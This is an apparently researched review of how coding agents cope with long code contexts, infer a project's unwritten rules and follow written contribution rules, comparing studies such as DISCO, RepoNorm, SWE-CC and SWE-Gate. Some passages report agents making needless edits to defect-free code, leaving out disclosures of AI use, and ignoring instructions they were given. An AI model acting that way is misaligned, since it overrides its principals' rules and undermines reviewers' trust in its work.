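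The researchers tested GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and two open Qwen models. They estimated how much the average score changed from the lower to the upper quartile of each property within a dataset, holding the other properties constant. Scores fell by 2.1 percentage points for scope, 1.6 for depth and 1.1 for dispersion, compared with 1.7 for length. The pattern varied between models, and Gemini 3.8 Flash did slightly better on questions with more evidence.

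These effects are real but small. In Qin and colleagues' statistical model, moving from shorter to longer texts lowers performance by 2.0 points when the evidence is widely dispersed and by 1.1 points when it is more compact. Qin and colleagues describe the effect more strongly, writing that performance "degrades sharply" with length when the evidence is dispersed.

The effects add up. Models scored 2.9 points below their average on the same dataset when questions had a lot of widely dispersed evidence, and 3.6 points above it when questions had little evidence, located close together. The lowest scores, 8 points below average, were on questions that combined high dispersion with deep reasoning. But 62% of those questions came from a single dataset, SciTrek, in which models must count and compare things across collections of scientific articles. Without SciTrek, the extra drop in scores from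 deep reasoning over dispersed evidence almost disappeared.

The effects may be small partly because the researchers compared questions only within each dataset, which left out differences between kinds of task. Nobody had filled these texts with near misses either. The evidence on real documents suggests that a model reading a codebase will have the most trouble where the answer depends on all of the relevant code and that code is scattered among similar code. It doesn't support the idea that performance collapses whenever a text is long.

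### When the model has exactly the right files

Giving a model only the files it needs removes the difficulties of length and search. *RepoReasoner* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) did this with tests from 14 Python projects. It recorded which files each test used when it ran, hid the test's expected result, and asked models to predict that result from those files. Older benchmarks, such as LongCodeU (2025), mostly asked models to retrieve code from a repository or answer questions about it.

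The prompt held up to 10,000 tokens, about 1% of a million-token window. Given the right files, DeepSeek-R1, the best of seven models, predicted 69.1% of the results correctly on its first attempt. When BM25 keyword search chose the files, the model's score fell to 58.5%, and raising the limit to 30,000 tokens left it at 58.3%. Better file selection therefore added about 11 points, but almost a third of the predictions were still wrong. Some of those were wrong only in format. In a sample of failures, wrong values made up 50% to 83% of each model's errors.

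The researchers also changed the tests' inputs, and DeepSeek-R1's score fell to 65.0%. They attribute the drop to memorisation of the original tests. But the program that rewrote the tests was meant to produce more complex cases, so the score may have fallen because the new tests were harder.

In a second task, models had to list the files that a test runs through. GPT-4.1-Mini named only 36% of these files when its prompt contained no others. Of the files it named, 91% were correct. Gemini 2.5 Flash did best, naming 56%. Wang and colleagues conclude that models notice direct imports but fail to follow longer chains of imports. The 20,000-token limit may have kept some files in the longest chains out of the prompt, which would lower the scores however well the models followed the chains.

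All seven models are old by now, and none could run the code, whereas a coding agent would run the test and read the result. Spiess and colleagues also found that newer models do far better on single functions. RepoReasoner is therefore weak evidence about current agents, but it does separate two problems that are easy to confuse. Choosing the right files removes the distractors, but the model still has to work out how those files act together.

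Ordinary training text gives a model little practice at using distant context. In *OctoLong*, Paul, Helm and colleagues (2026) took the last 8,000 tokens of long texts and counted how many became much easier to predict when a model saw all the preceding text rather than only the nearest part. The share was 0.9% in books and 1.8% in code from single repositories. A model can therefore predict almost all of this text well without using anything far away.

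The researchers built training texts with more distant connections. Their program started from a Python file and used the "go to definition" function of code editors to find the source of each function or class the file uses, including code from other repositories. It repeated this for the code it found, up to ten times or until it had 128,000 tokens, and placed each definition before the code that needs it. In the resulting texts, about 7% of the final tokens depended on distant text.

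They then trained open Qwen models with up to 14 billion weights on a mixture that was 12% this new material. On three tests of understanding long code, the version with 8 billion weights scored 3.0 to 3.5 points higher than the same model trained on an equally large standard mixture. It also scored 4 to 5 points higher on two tests of tool use. The new material may not explain all of these gains, because the two mixtures differed in other ways. For instance, books made up 30% of the standard mixture and less than 10% of the new one. Paul and colleagues did not test larger models or texts beyond 128,000 tokens. Their method teaches a general skill of following connections in code, so the shop's model would still have to read the shop's own files.

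### Splitting the reading among several models

A harness can split the text among many models instead of giving it all to one. *DISCO* (Chen, Lai and colleagues, 2026) cuts the text into pieces of 4,096 tokens and assigns each piece to a small "worker" model. A million tokens would need about 245 workers.

1. A larger model, the driver, breaks the question into simple lookups, such as finding a person's date of birth.
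2. The workers carry out the lookups on their own pieces at the same time and return what they find.
3. The driver combines the findings without ever seeing the original text.
4. If the findings don't answer the question, the driver plans more lookups, for up to ten rounds.

This saves computation because standard attention compares every token with every other, so the work grows roughly with the square of the length. Cutting a text into 245 pieces reduces the comparisons in one pass by a factor of about 245.

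The table shows accuracy with Qwen3-14B as the driver, or as the only model where there is no driver. LongBench v2 has multiple-choice questions about real texts, and RULER-QA hides the facts needed to answer a question in a long artificial text.

| Method | LongBench v2, 32,000–128,000 tokens | LongBench v2, over 128,000 tokens | RULER-QA, 1 million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole text in one prompt | 42.3% | 38.9% (text cut to 128,000 tokens) | Not reported |
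| Embedding search | 38.5% | 40.9% | 23.5% |
| Workers read one after another | 23.3% | 36.1% | 42.3% |
| Workers read in parallel, one round | 31.1% | 33.7% | 75.5% |
| DISCO | 41.8% | 48.7% | 77.9% |
| DISCO with extra training for the driver | 43.7% | 50.9% | 77.0% |

Chen and colleagues emphasise DISCO's gain over a single prompt on the longest texts, from 38.9% to 48.7%. But the single prompt left out the middle of those texts to fit the model's input limit. The first column is a fairer comparison because both methods had all the text, and there DISCO scored 41.8% while the single prompt scored 42.3%. DISCO did raise the accuracy of the smaller Qwen3-8B on the first-column texts, from 28.8% to 34.4%.

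With a strong model, Gemini 3 Pro, as the driver, the benefit of DISCO was its lower cost. It scored 71.3% on the longest texts, compared with 72.2% for the single prompt, but reduced the cost of the whole evaluation from $126.70 to $20.40. The method also tolerated workers missing some facts. Accuracy stayed stable when the researchers discarded up to 20% of the facts the workers had found, but dropped sharply when they discarded 30% or more.

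Anthropic found larger gains for a strong model in web research. On BrowseComp, a set of questions whose answers are hard to find online, a single Mythos 5 agent scored 88.0% and a group of agents working in parallel scored 93.3%. A team of ten agents was also 2.7 times as fast as the single agent, though it used more tokens. The single agent's harness summarised the session whenever it reached 200,000 tokens, a fifth of the available window, so Anthropic evidently didn't think filling the window was the best way to use it.

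Separate agents may help partly because they keep failed attempts out of the main agent's window. *Diagnosing and Mitigating Context Rot in Long-horizon Search* (Xia, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied four open models on web research and found that they often gave up, or offered a wrong answer they were unsure of, long before their windows were full. This became more common as unsuccessful searches accumulated. Telling the models to continue hardly helped. On BrowseComp, the share of GLM-4.7's runs that ended this way fell only from 58.2% to 57.8%.

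When the main agent could delegate searches to sub-agents that returned only a summary, Qwen3.5's average accuracy over three benchmarks rose from 54.4% to 64.9%, and GLM-4.7's from 51.8% to 57.5%. Both models made more than twice as many tool calls on BrowseComp, and Xia and colleagues attribute the improvement to this additional searching. GLM-4.7 averaged even higher, 60.4%, when the harness summarised its session instead.

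A system like DISCO would solve the shop's vocabulary problem. If the driver asked what the text says about repeating a refund request, the worker with the page about reversals could recognise the answer despite the different wording. But the driver would have to think of that question. The long-context benchmarks all include a question that specifies what to look for, whereas the shop's agent has only a request to make refunds more reliable. The worker with the refund function wouldn't flag the problem either. It would have no reason to find the lack of retries unusual, because the functions that do retry would be in other workers' pieces.

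## Can a model infer a rule that nobody wrote down?

An agent that compares all of the shop's payment functions will see that only the refund function doesn't retry. It then has to work out whether somebody left the retry out on purpose, but the function looks the same either way.

### Requirement, habit or copied accident

Repeated code raises the same problem. Suppose five functions in the shop's program write a log entry before contacting the payment company. The entry may be required because auditors read the log, or it may only be a habit of the programmer who wrote the functions. Or someone may have added it to one function while debugging, and colleagues may then have copied that function four times.

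Bayes' theorem gives a rough idea of how much the repetition should count. Assume a probability of 0.3, before counting any instances, that a pattern like this is a rule, and assume that every function follows the rule if it exists. If it doesn't exist, each function still has a one-in-two chance of showing the pattern by accident. After *n* independent instances, the probability of a rule is

0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.5ⁿ).

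Five independent instances raise the probability from 0.3 to about 0.93. If the five are copies of one function, they count as a single instance and raise it only to about 0.46.

A habit is harder to rule out than an accident. If the programmer would write the log entry 95% of the time without any rule, 0.95 replaces 0.5 in the formula, and five instances raise the probability of a rule only to 0.36. The agent would learn more from instances by other programmers.

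The missing retry is a single exception, so there is nothing to count, but the project's history shows that someone once removed the retry. If such a removal is, say, twenty times as likely with a rule against retries as without one, the probability that the rule exists rises from 0.3 to 0.90. These numbers are invented, but they show why an agent should look for independent cases and past decisions instead of counting matching lines.

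Researchers were working on this before the current models existed. In 2014, Allamanis and colleagues built NATURALIZE, which used a statistical language model to learn a project's naming and formatting conventions (described in He, Zhang and colleagues, *Acquiring and Verifying Repository Norms for Coding Agents*, 2026). Such a model captures what is usual in a project. That is enough for names and formatting, where reviewers want consistency whether or not anyone made a rule, but not for refunds, where the unusual function is the correct one.

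### How RepoNorm tests a suspected rule

He and colleagues built a tool, RepoNorm, that looks for a project's rules before an agent starts any task. It stores each rule in four parts: the required behaviour, the scope (which files or functions the rule covers), the triggering condition, and any exception. At the shop, one rule might be to retry up to three times (behaviour) in functions that contact the payment company (scope) when no answer arrives (condition), except for refunds (exception).

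RepoNorm takes some rules from written sources, such as contribution guides and settings. It infers others from code, as it does with Jinja, a library that fills in text templates. Jinja's filters are functions that transform a value, for example by picking the first item of a list.

1. A language model reads the code in small units and notes what each one does. It notes that the filters `first` and `random` both return a special "undefined" value when the list is empty.
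2. The model proposes a rule: filters that reduce a list to a single value return "undefined" for an empty list. It also proposes a search that would find every function the rule might cover.
3. Ordinary software runs the search, so the model cannot pick only the examples that fit. The model then checks the functions found, or a sample of them if there are too many. `first`, `last`, `random`, `min` and `max` fit the rule. `sum` and `join` contradict it, because the sum of an empty list is normally zero and joining an empty list gives an empty text.
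4. The model narrows the rule to filters that *select* an item from the list, which leaves out `sum` and `join`. RepoNorm then checks the narrower rule again.
5. If a specific question remains, RepoNorm searches the project's history. Some of Jinja's filters also have asynchronous versions, which can wait for data without blocking the program. Here RepoNorm can ask whether the behaviour survived when Jinja's developers moved those versions into the same file as the ordinary ones. It did, which suggests that they meant to keep it.
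6. A final check accepts the rule, rejects it or leaves it for review. History alone can neither establish a rule nor refute it.

RepoNorm also avoids counting copies as separate evidence. `min` and `max` share a helper function, so the five filters provide at most four independent instances. With the invented numbers above, counting four instances instead of five lowers the probability of a rule from 0.93 to 0.87.

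A second example concerns Tiktoken, a library that splits text into tokens. Some characters, including many emoji, can be stored as two codes called surrogates, which cause an error in Tiktoken's fast encoder. The existing function catches the error, repairs the text and tries again, and a comment explains why. A coding agent running DeepSeek V4 Flash had to add a way to encode long texts in chunks. It kept the repair in the old code but left it out of the new code, which called the same encoder. Its change still passed all 18 functional checks.

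Only one piece of code supports tiktoken's rule, so counting examples alone would leave the rule's probability at 0.46. The comment raises it by giving a reason that also applies to any new code that calls the encoder.

### What RepoNorm achieved

He and colleagues tested RepoNorm on their benchmark, RepoNormBench, which has 121 tasks from six fairly small Python projects. Automatic checks measured how many of the applicable rules each change followed. The table compares agents with and without RepoNorm's rules. Contribution rules cover things like tests, documentation and change logs, while behavioural rules cover what the program does and how other code can use it.

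| Coding model | Rules the task description omitted | Contribution rules | Behavioural rules | Passed the functional tests | Passed the tests and met every rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 52.1% → 61.3% | 33.8% → 49.2% | 96.5% → 96.0% | 59.5% → 68.6% | 3.3% → 8.3% |
| Qwen 3.5 Flash | 50.1% → 55.8% | 32.2% → 43.4% | 94.8% → 93.8% | 44.6% → 52.1% | 2.5% → 5.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 43.4% → 49.7% | 25.3% → 33.3% | 87.6% → 90.3% | 30.6% → 36.4% | 0.8% → 1.7% |

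RepoNorm helped the agents follow more of the rules that their task descriptions left out, by six to nine percentage points. The gains on functional tests were not statistically significant. Even with RepoNorm, the best agent passed the tests and met every rule on only ten of the 121 tasks. This standard is even stricter than SWE-SHIELD's, since a task has more than eight applicable rules on average. All three coding models are small and cheap, so the low scores are weak evidence of how well the best current agents would do.

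The rules RepoNorm produced were mostly correct. GPT-6 Astra judged 258 of 300 sampled rules (86%) accurate in every part, and it usually agreed with two human reviewers on a smaller sample. But RepoNorm fully captured only 22% of the rules that mattered for the tasks. A more permissive version captured 52.5%, but its accuracy fell to 75%.

These results are weaker evidence of inference than they look. Most of the improvement was in following contribution rules, which projects often write down. Under Jinja's contribution guide, for example, every code change needs a change-log entry. An agent running Qwen 3.5 Flash passed all 171 functional checks on one Jinja task but left the entry out. Compliance with behavioural rules, which more often have to be inferred from code, had little room to improve because the agents already followed about nine in ten of them. The experiment also didn't separate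 the rules RepoNorm found in documents from those it inferred, so it doesn't show how much the inferred ones contributed.

### Rules from running programs

Rules can also come from how a program behaves when it runs. Daikon, a long-established tool, looks for invariants, which are statements that are always true at a given point in a program. It generates candidates from a fixed set of templates, such as "this number is never negative", and discards any that a run contradicts.

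*Template-Free Dynamic Invariant Detection* (Arvan, Ernst and Kellogg, 2026) replaces the templates with a language model. Its tool, Oca, asks the model for statements about each function and then runs the project's tests to refute the wrong ones. For a function in the Java framework Spring that converts data between types, Oca found that if the data already has a suitable type, the function returns it unchanged. Daikon found only that the function does not modify one internal component.

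A statement can survive the tests only because no test happens to contradict it. Reviewers who didn't know which tool had produced each statement judged this to be true of 9 of 50 statements from Oca (18%) and 38 of 50 from Daikon (76%). Oca's statements also exposed 9 of 25 real bugs, compared with 4 for Daikon. In this comparison, the model-based tool was much better than the template-based one at picking out the regularities that mattered.

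But running a program can only refute statements about what the program does. Oca might propose that a refund that gets no answer always ends up on the staff's list. No test would contradict this, so Oca would report that it holds, even if refunds ended up there only because the programmer forgot the retry.

A tool needs other evidence to learn what a program *should* do. *LLM-Based Invariant Testing for Software Functional Bugs* (2026) makes this distinction and gets the intended behaviour from documentation. In *SemLoc* (2026), language models used failing tests to write 3.4 statements per program, which ranked the faulty line first in 32.2% of programs. Daikon, which learned only from passing tests, produced 78 statements per program but ranked the faulty line first in 3.8%.

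Without such evidence, a tool may treat a fault as a rule. *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing* (2026) describes an earlier study in which models wrote tests from faulty code. The tests treated the faults as correct behaviour, and the share of faults they detected fell from 25% to about 14%.

Models can often recognise the purpose of faulty code, though. In *Seeking Specifications*, Granberry, Ahrendt and Johansson (2025) gave DeepSeek-R1 four versions of each of 50 short C programs: the original, one with a subtle bug, one with meaningless function names, and one with both. In nearly 600 attempts to describe what the programs should do, the model misjudged the purpose only three times. Each time, the program had both a bug and meaningless names, and the bug had made the code look like a different program that also made sense.

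Many of these programs were textbook exercises that the model recognised, so they were easier than a company's private code. The three failures are perhaps more relevant to the shop. A refund function makes sense with or without a retry, so a model cannot tell from the function alone which version the business needs.

The model's descriptions also didn't always reflect what it had detected. It identified that a palindrome checker started its comparison one character too far along, but still described the faulty behaviour because it treated the task as describing the code as given. When the prompt mentioned that the code might contain bugs, the model described the intended behaviour instead.

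### Reasons in the project's history

Commits and discussions sometimes state the reason for a change. In *Recovering Fine-Grained Code Change Rationale from Multiple Software Artifacts*, Sun, Saha and colleagues (2026) traced the reasons for 63 changes in five Java projects. Commit messages mostly gave the goal of a change. The need for the change and the alternatives developers had rejected appeared more often in problem reports and pull requests.

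One commit in OkHttp, a library for sending web requests, has the message "Dropping ALPN support". (ALPN lets two computers agree on a protocol when they connect.) The message doesn't explain the decision. A comment in the code mentions a bug in Android 4.4, and two problem reports explain that the feature could crash programs there. One report also lists the workarounds the developers considered.

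Sun and colleagues built a tool, Argus, in which a language model picks out the sentences that give a change's goal, need or alternatives and summarises them. On 50 test commits it found 93.2% of these sentences, but only 51.4% of the sentences it picked were correct. These errors may be acceptable if a person checks the summary against its sources, but they would be riskier for an agent that treats every selected sentence as a reason. Argus also cannot recover a reason that nobody recorded. At the shop, "fix refund bug" gives a goal, but the need is in a support ticket outside the repository.

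### Rules from code reviews

Yu and colleagues took the rules for SWE-SHIELD from code reviews, which usually contain more reasons than commits do. *From Code Review Comments to Reuse in Production* (Asada, Nakasaka and colleagues, 2026) describes Kleene, a tool that the company GA technologies uses in its daily work to turn old review comments into rules for an automatic reviewer.

Before Kleene makes a rule from a reviewer's comment, it hides the comment and has a language model review the same change up to three times. If the model makes the same point, no rule is needed. This roughly tests how much of a reviewer's knowledge a model can supply by itself. Of 974 comment threads with a recorded result, the model missed the reviewer's point in 627 and apparently made it in the other 347 (36%). That figure isn't a general success rate for inferring rules, because earlier filters had already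 removed many threads, another language model judged the matches, and some comments may have been about ordinary bugs.

Turning a comment on one change into a rule for future changes also involves inference. Asada and colleagues examined 56 clauses, from 12 rules, that Kleene had later cited as reasons. Only two were explicit in the original comments, while 38 added conditions or steps to something a reviewer had written. The researchers could find no matching passage for the other 16.

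In one case, a reviewer had suggested a minimum and maximum length for a list of identifiers. The model added the reason that work done once per item grows with the length of the list. Two months later, Kleene cited that reason when objecting to code that sent an error notification for every record in a loop. The objection was sensible and led to a fix, but the reviewer had never made it. The model had used its knowledge of programming to generalise from one example. Generalising this way could also impose a rule that the team doesn't have.

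The researchers then used 20 constructed changes, ten of which contained a problem, to compare the extracted rules with the raw comments. With no extra information, a model fully described three of the ten problems. It described eight with the raw comments and all ten with the rules, though the gap between eight and ten could be chance. The rules seemed to help more with exceptions. In five cases where an exception applied, the model wrongly demanded a change four times with the raw comments and twice with the rules. But the exceptions in this test came from the extracted rules, which gave the rules an advantage.

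In production, 464 rules had at least one chance to apply over 65 days. Kleene cited 259 of them, and 94 led to a recorded change in the code. The 205 rules it didn't cite may have been useless, or the situations they cover may not have come up.

### Redoing old work

An agent can also learn a project's rules from the mistakes it makes when redoing work that people have already done. Jiang and colleagues remove the body of an existing function and have an agent rewrite it from a description. They run both versions on the same inputs, show the agent where the results differ, and let it revise its version up to three times. The agent then writes down what it got wrong.

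This might work well for the refund function. An agent rewriting it could easily add a retry, and an input in which the payment company doesn't answer would reveal the difference. The agent would then note that refunds go to the staff's list. But the method treats the existing code as correct, so it would record a forgotten retry the same way.

Jiang and colleagues' results are less clear-cut than their conclusion that practice is essential because reading the source cannot recover such knowledge. The unaided agent solved 19.1% of the 131 tasks. It solved 27.5% with notes from reading the code, delivered whenever it opened the relevant functions, and 32.1% with notes from practice. Reading therefore produced almost two-thirds of the improvement, and practice added about six more solved tasks.

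Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Commit*, apply the same idea to whole changes and compare it to onboarding a new engineer. An agent running Claude Opus 4.6 attempted 24 old changes without seeing the solutions, compared each attempt with the real commit, and kept notes on the differences. It then worked on seven later tasks. In the best of four settings, the files it changed had an 80% overlap with those the developers had changed, compared with 61% for an agent without notes.

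Averaged over the four settings, the agent scored 78% with notes and 68% without. The agent without notes was the same in all four settings, but its scores ranged from 61% to 72%, so much of the 19-point gap may be chance. In one setting, judges preferred the code style of the agent without notes slightly more often. The method seems to help an agent find where a change belongs, but seven tasks are too few to be sure.

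### Would a newcomer do better?

*Why AI Agents Still Need You* (2025) reports that agents were sometimes poor collaborators because they lacked the tacit knowledge of experienced developers. In its example, an agent's explanation of some code seemed to contradict a maintainer's comment on the same problem. The maintainer had written this knowledge down, so the agent may have needed better search more than experience.

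The closest measured comparison is between agents and human contributors in general, not newcomers specifically. *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (2025) found that open-source projects accepted 83.8% of 567 pull requests made with Claude Code, compared with 91.0% of pull requests made by people. Projects can also reject pull requests for many reasons besides a broken rule. A fairer test would give agents and experienced programmers the same unfamiliar repository and ask both to identify its rules, but none of these studies did that.

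Agents may also find problems that aren't there. *Fixed or Deleted?* (2026) points out that an agent reviewing its own change has to infer the project's rules from the code. When researchers asked agents to review changes with no defects, the agents usually edited the code anyway. An agent like that could easily mistake the missing retry for a defect.

### What the code cannot settle

A model has a good chance of inferring a rule when several independent pieces of code follow it and counterexamples show where the rule stops applying, as in Jinja. It can also infer an agreement between parts of a program if breaking that agreement changes the results, because comparison with working code will reveal the mistake. It can apply a rule that appears only once if someone recorded the reason for it, as in Tiktoken.

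Some rules cannot be identified from a repository, however capable the model is. Suppose two shops have identical repositories, including commit messages, and in both cases the payment company has just started to recognise repeated refund requests. At the first shop, the finance manager still resends stuck refunds by hand every morning, so an automatic retry could pay customers twice. At the second, nobody has checked the stuck refunds for a year, and a retry would get those customers their money. A model that reads only the repository has the same evidence in both cases, so by Bayes' theorem that evidence cannot change how likely one case is relative to the other.

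The same limit applies to a rule whose reason has expired without leaving a trace in the code, and to a rule for a situation the program has never had to handle, such as a legal limit in a country where the shop doesn't yet sell. A model may still guess correctly from general knowledge of how businesses work, but it cannot confirm the guess from the repository. An experienced programmer with only the repository would face the same limit and have to ask the finance manager.

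## Do agents follow project rules once these are written down?

Suppose the shop's engineers ask the finance manager about refunds and write down the answer: "Never retry a refund. Put it on the staff's list instead." A later agent might never open the file that contains this rule. It might read the rule but not apply it, or try to apply it and get the code wrong. Better search would help only with the first of these problems.

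### Rules in a project's own documentation

Many open-source projects publish rules for contributors. *Correct Code, Broken Contributions?* (Dang, Goh and colleagues, 2026) turns the documentation of 12 projects into a benchmark called SWE-CC. Claude Opus 5 extracted 1,759 rules from the documentation, and the researchers kept the 823 that are mandatory, concern a contributor's own work and leave evidence that a program can inspect. The model then wrote a short program to check each rule. For example, SymPy limits the first line of a commit message to 71 characters, so its check measures that line in every commit the agent made.

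Agents cannot rely on common practice alone, because only 12 of the 823 rules closely resemble a rule in another project. Some projects' rules conflict. Django requires an issue number in commit messages, while Flask prohibits one. Django's rules also call for the past tense and a full stop at the end, while most projects' rules call for the opposite.

The 500 tasks come from SWE-bench Verified, but the agent has to prepare a whole contribution, including commits, tests and a description for the reviewers. In the prompt, Dang and colleagues either linked to the rule documents and told the agent to consult them before starting, or told it to read a single local file that listed all the project's rules. The table shows the share of applicable rules that agents followed, first with links and then with the local file.

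| Model | Tried to fetch the linked documents (mini-SWE-agent / OpenHands) | Rules followed, mini-SWE-agent | Rules followed, OpenHands |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 50.0% / 75.6% | 51.8% → 67.6% | 55.3% → 67.5% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 10.0% / 2.8% | 53.9% → 65.3% | 56.3% → 66.8% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 34.8% / 51.0% | 61.3% → 67.7% | 63.8% → 71.2% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 3.6% / 3.6% | 55.9% → 56.9% | 57.2% → 62.4% |

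When given links to the rule documents, agents tried to fetch them in only 28.9% of runs and got any rule text in 12.6%. Some attempts failed because the harness cut off long output. The agents still followed about 57% of the applicable rules. Since so few runs contained any rule text, most of this compliance must have come from general habits or from imitating the surrounding code.

With the local file, agents opened the rules in 91.6% of runs. Average compliance rose by 8.75 percentage points to about 66%, so providing the file removed only about a fifth of the violations. The best result was 71.2%. Kimi K2.5's compliance rose by only one percentage point in mini-SWE-agent, where it opened the file in fewer than half of its runs.

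The file helped far more with some rules than with others. In OpenHands, compliance with commit conventions rose from 63.4% to 90.1%, which suggests that most earlier violations happened because the agents didn't know the conventions. Compliance barely changed for language style, from 84.2% to 85.9%, and rose from 20.6% to only 30.7% for rules about AI-assisted contributions. The agents can't be blamed for all of that last low score, because some of these rules require a person to certify that they have read and understood the change. But the agents also left out statements that AI had been used, which they could easily have written.

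Dang and colleagues label 529 of the 823 checks as approximate. The check for Django's past-tense rule, for instance, looks for a verb ending in "-ed" or one of 118 irregular forms. It agreed with a human reader on 99.6% of commits, but other checks are cruder, and two human reviewers accepted 87.2% of a sample of 150. Using only the 294 exact checks changes no compliance rate by more than 4.7 points, and the average gain from the local file grows to almost 13 points. A bigger limitation is that the test didn't include the strongest models, such as Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, so 71.2% is not the best that current agents can do.

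### One rule, stated in the prompt

An agent in SWE-CC may have to keep track of more than a hundred rules, while *SWE-Gate* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an agent only one. It builds 303 repair tasks in 75 Python projects around rules from real code reviews. Each task has one test for the bug and a separate test for the rule.

In one task, a program silently accepts a type of data that it cannot export. The repair must make it raise an error, and the project's rule requires the error message to name the unsupported type. A patch that raises a vague error passes the functional test but fails the test for the rule. For every task, the researchers made sure that one patch could pass both tests and that another, natural-looking patch passed only the functional test.

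When the agents had the rule in their prompt, 644 of their patches fixed the bug, but 221 of these (34%) broke the rule. The table compares results without and with the rule in the prompt.

| Model | Fixed the bug | Share of those fixes that followed the rule | Did both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 75.6% → 74.9% | 54.6% → 70.5% | 41.3% → 52.8% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 70.0% → 66.7% | 54.2% → 64.4% | 38.0% → 42.9% |
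| GPT-5.4-mini | 71.6% → 61.7% | 50.7% → 64.2% | 36.3% → 39.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 15.8% → 9.2% | 20.8% → 46.4% | 3.3% → 4.3% |

Stating the rule removed about a third of GPT-5.5's violations, a larger effect than guidance had in SWE-SHIELD. But it seems to have made weaker models fix fewer bugs. GPT-5.4-mini's fix rate was almost ten percentage points lower when it also had a rule to follow. Each model attempted each task only once per condition, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

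The three stronger models did worst on rules that apply beyond the reported failure. When a rule required the repair to cover related cases too, 46% to 63% of their working fixes did so. When a rule required keeping a missing value distinct from an empty one, 74% to 82% did. Some of the 221 failures are probably programming mistakes rather than disregard for the rule, since an agent that covers four related cases but overlooks a fifth still fails the test.

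### When following the rules makes the program harder to write

In *Constraint decay* (Dente, Satriani and Papotti, 2026), the agents mostly obeyed their requirements, but their programs worked less well. Each task was to build the same web service from scratch, with the same 19 operations and the same tests, using a named web framework (ready-made code that handles requests to a site). The researchers then added up to three further requirements: a division of the code into four layers, a particular database, and a particular library for accessing it.

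Eight combinations of model and harness passed more than half of the test checks when the framework was the only requirement. Adding all three further requirements lowered their pass rates by an average of 30 percentage points. In OpenHands, MiniMax-M2.5 fell from 95.6% to 78.6%, and Qwen3-Coder-Next fell from 73.0% to 27.6%.

A program that broke a requirement scored zero, but removing this penalty reduces the average drop only from 30 points to 28. Of 194 failed runs by Qwen3-Coder-Next, 1% involved outright violations and 71% involved logic errors, such as database queries that returned the wrong records.

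Dente and colleagues attribute the decline to accumulating requirements. But the individual requirements had very different effects. Naming a database lowered scores by 14 or 19 points, depending on which one, while the four layers lowered them by 9 and the access library by less than 2. GPT-5.2 even scored higher with all three requirements (48.0%) than with two (27.1%). A program that has to use a real database is presumably harder to write than one that can store its data any way that works. The experiment is therefore better evidence about difficult requirements than about long lists of rules.

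The researchers also removed features from finished versions of the service and asked agents to restore them. Nobody listed the requirements, so the agents had to infer the conventions from the existing code. The best agent completed 55% of these tasks.

### Do instruction files help?

Agents don't need to open an instruction file such as AGENTS.md, because the harness loads it at the start. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such files help agents complete tasks. The projects in SWE-bench don't have these files, so the researchers collected 138 new tasks from 12 lesser-known Python projects whose developers had written one. They also had agents generate files for these projects and for 300 SWE-bench tasks.

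Neither developer-written nor generated files made a significant difference to task success compared with having no file. Developer-written files raised it by 2.4% on average, while generated files lowered it by 0.5% on SWE-bench and 2% on the new tasks. Generated files also increased costs by 20% to 23%, and developer-written files by up to 19%, because the agents ran more tests and read more of the repository.

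The agents did act on the files. They used `uv`, a tool for managing Python packages, 1.6 times per task when the file mentioned it and fewer than 0.01 times when it didn't. Some of this gap may exist because the projects that mention `uv` are the ones that need it. Most of the files also had an overview of the codebase, but these overviews didn't help agents reach the relevant code any sooner.

An earlier study by Lulla and colleagues found that instruction files make agents faster. Khatri (2026), in *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, tried to explain the disagreement by testing Claude Code and Codex on up to 17 tasks from three projects. The agents had no instruction file, the whole file in the prompt, or a set of pages to consult when needed. They solved between 53% and 59% of the tasks in every condition. But the experiment was small, and Khatri calculated that it would miss even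 a 30-point effect more than 40% of the time.

Khatri examined the attempts that failed only a few tests and concluded that the agents lacked programming skill, not knowledge of the project. One task needed code that renews a login token before it expires, but the agent wrote code that retried after a failure. This example doesn't clearly support Khatri's conclusion, because the project's file apparently didn't say when to renew the token, and a single sentence about that might well have fixed the problem.

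An instruction can also save time without changing the result. One project's file included a warning that the full test suite takes more than 20 minutes. With the file in its prompt, Claude Code ran the full suite an average of 2.4 times per attempt instead of 3.7 and finished about a quarter sooner, although this comparison covers only a handful of tasks.

Both studies measured success with functional tests, so they cannot show whether an instruction file prevents the kind of mistake that matters at the shop. Gloaguen and colleagues also rewrote their new tasks as detailed specifications, which left less for the file to add.

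### Individual instructions in real commits

*Do They Do as They Are Told?* (Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues, 2026) examines whether agents' commits follow written instructions. The researchers matched 621 versions of instruction files with 6,541 commits that agents made while those versions were in force. They used a language model to write scripts that checked whether a commit followed an instruction. They could check 2,053 instructions against at least one relevant commit.

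On average, agents followed an instruction in 59.8% of the relevant commits. They followed 54.4% of the instructions every time, 37.3% never, and only 8.3% some of the time. The researchers acknowledge that so few fell in between partly because half of the instructions had three or fewer relevant commits. But even among instructions with at least five, 86% were either always followed or never followed.

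Faulty scripts would produce much the same pattern. One of the researchers inspected 94 scripts and found that only 71.3% correctly implemented their instruction. The most common fault was treating an example in the file, such as a particular file name, as a requirement, which would make the script reject almost every commit. Other scripts approved commits that had nothing to do with the instruction. The scripts also read whole files rather than only the changed lines, so they could count old code written by someone else against an agent.

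There was also no comparison with agents that lacked the instruction, so some of the rules that agents always followed may be ones they would have followed anyway. The average of 59.8% is close to the rates in SWE-CC, but it is rough, and the 37.3% is probably a poor estimate of how many instructions agents really ignore.

### Why would an agent break a rule it has read?

GPT-5.5 broke the only rule in its prompt in almost 30% of its working SWE-Gate fixes, so long lists of rules cannot fully explain why agents break them. Long lists may still reduce compliance, and a single project in SWE-CC has up to 167 rules. A proper test would vary the number of rules while keeping the task equally difficult, but the requirements Dente and colleagues added changed both. Gloaguen and colleagues found that the length of an instruction file made no significant difference to task success, but they did not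 measure compliance.

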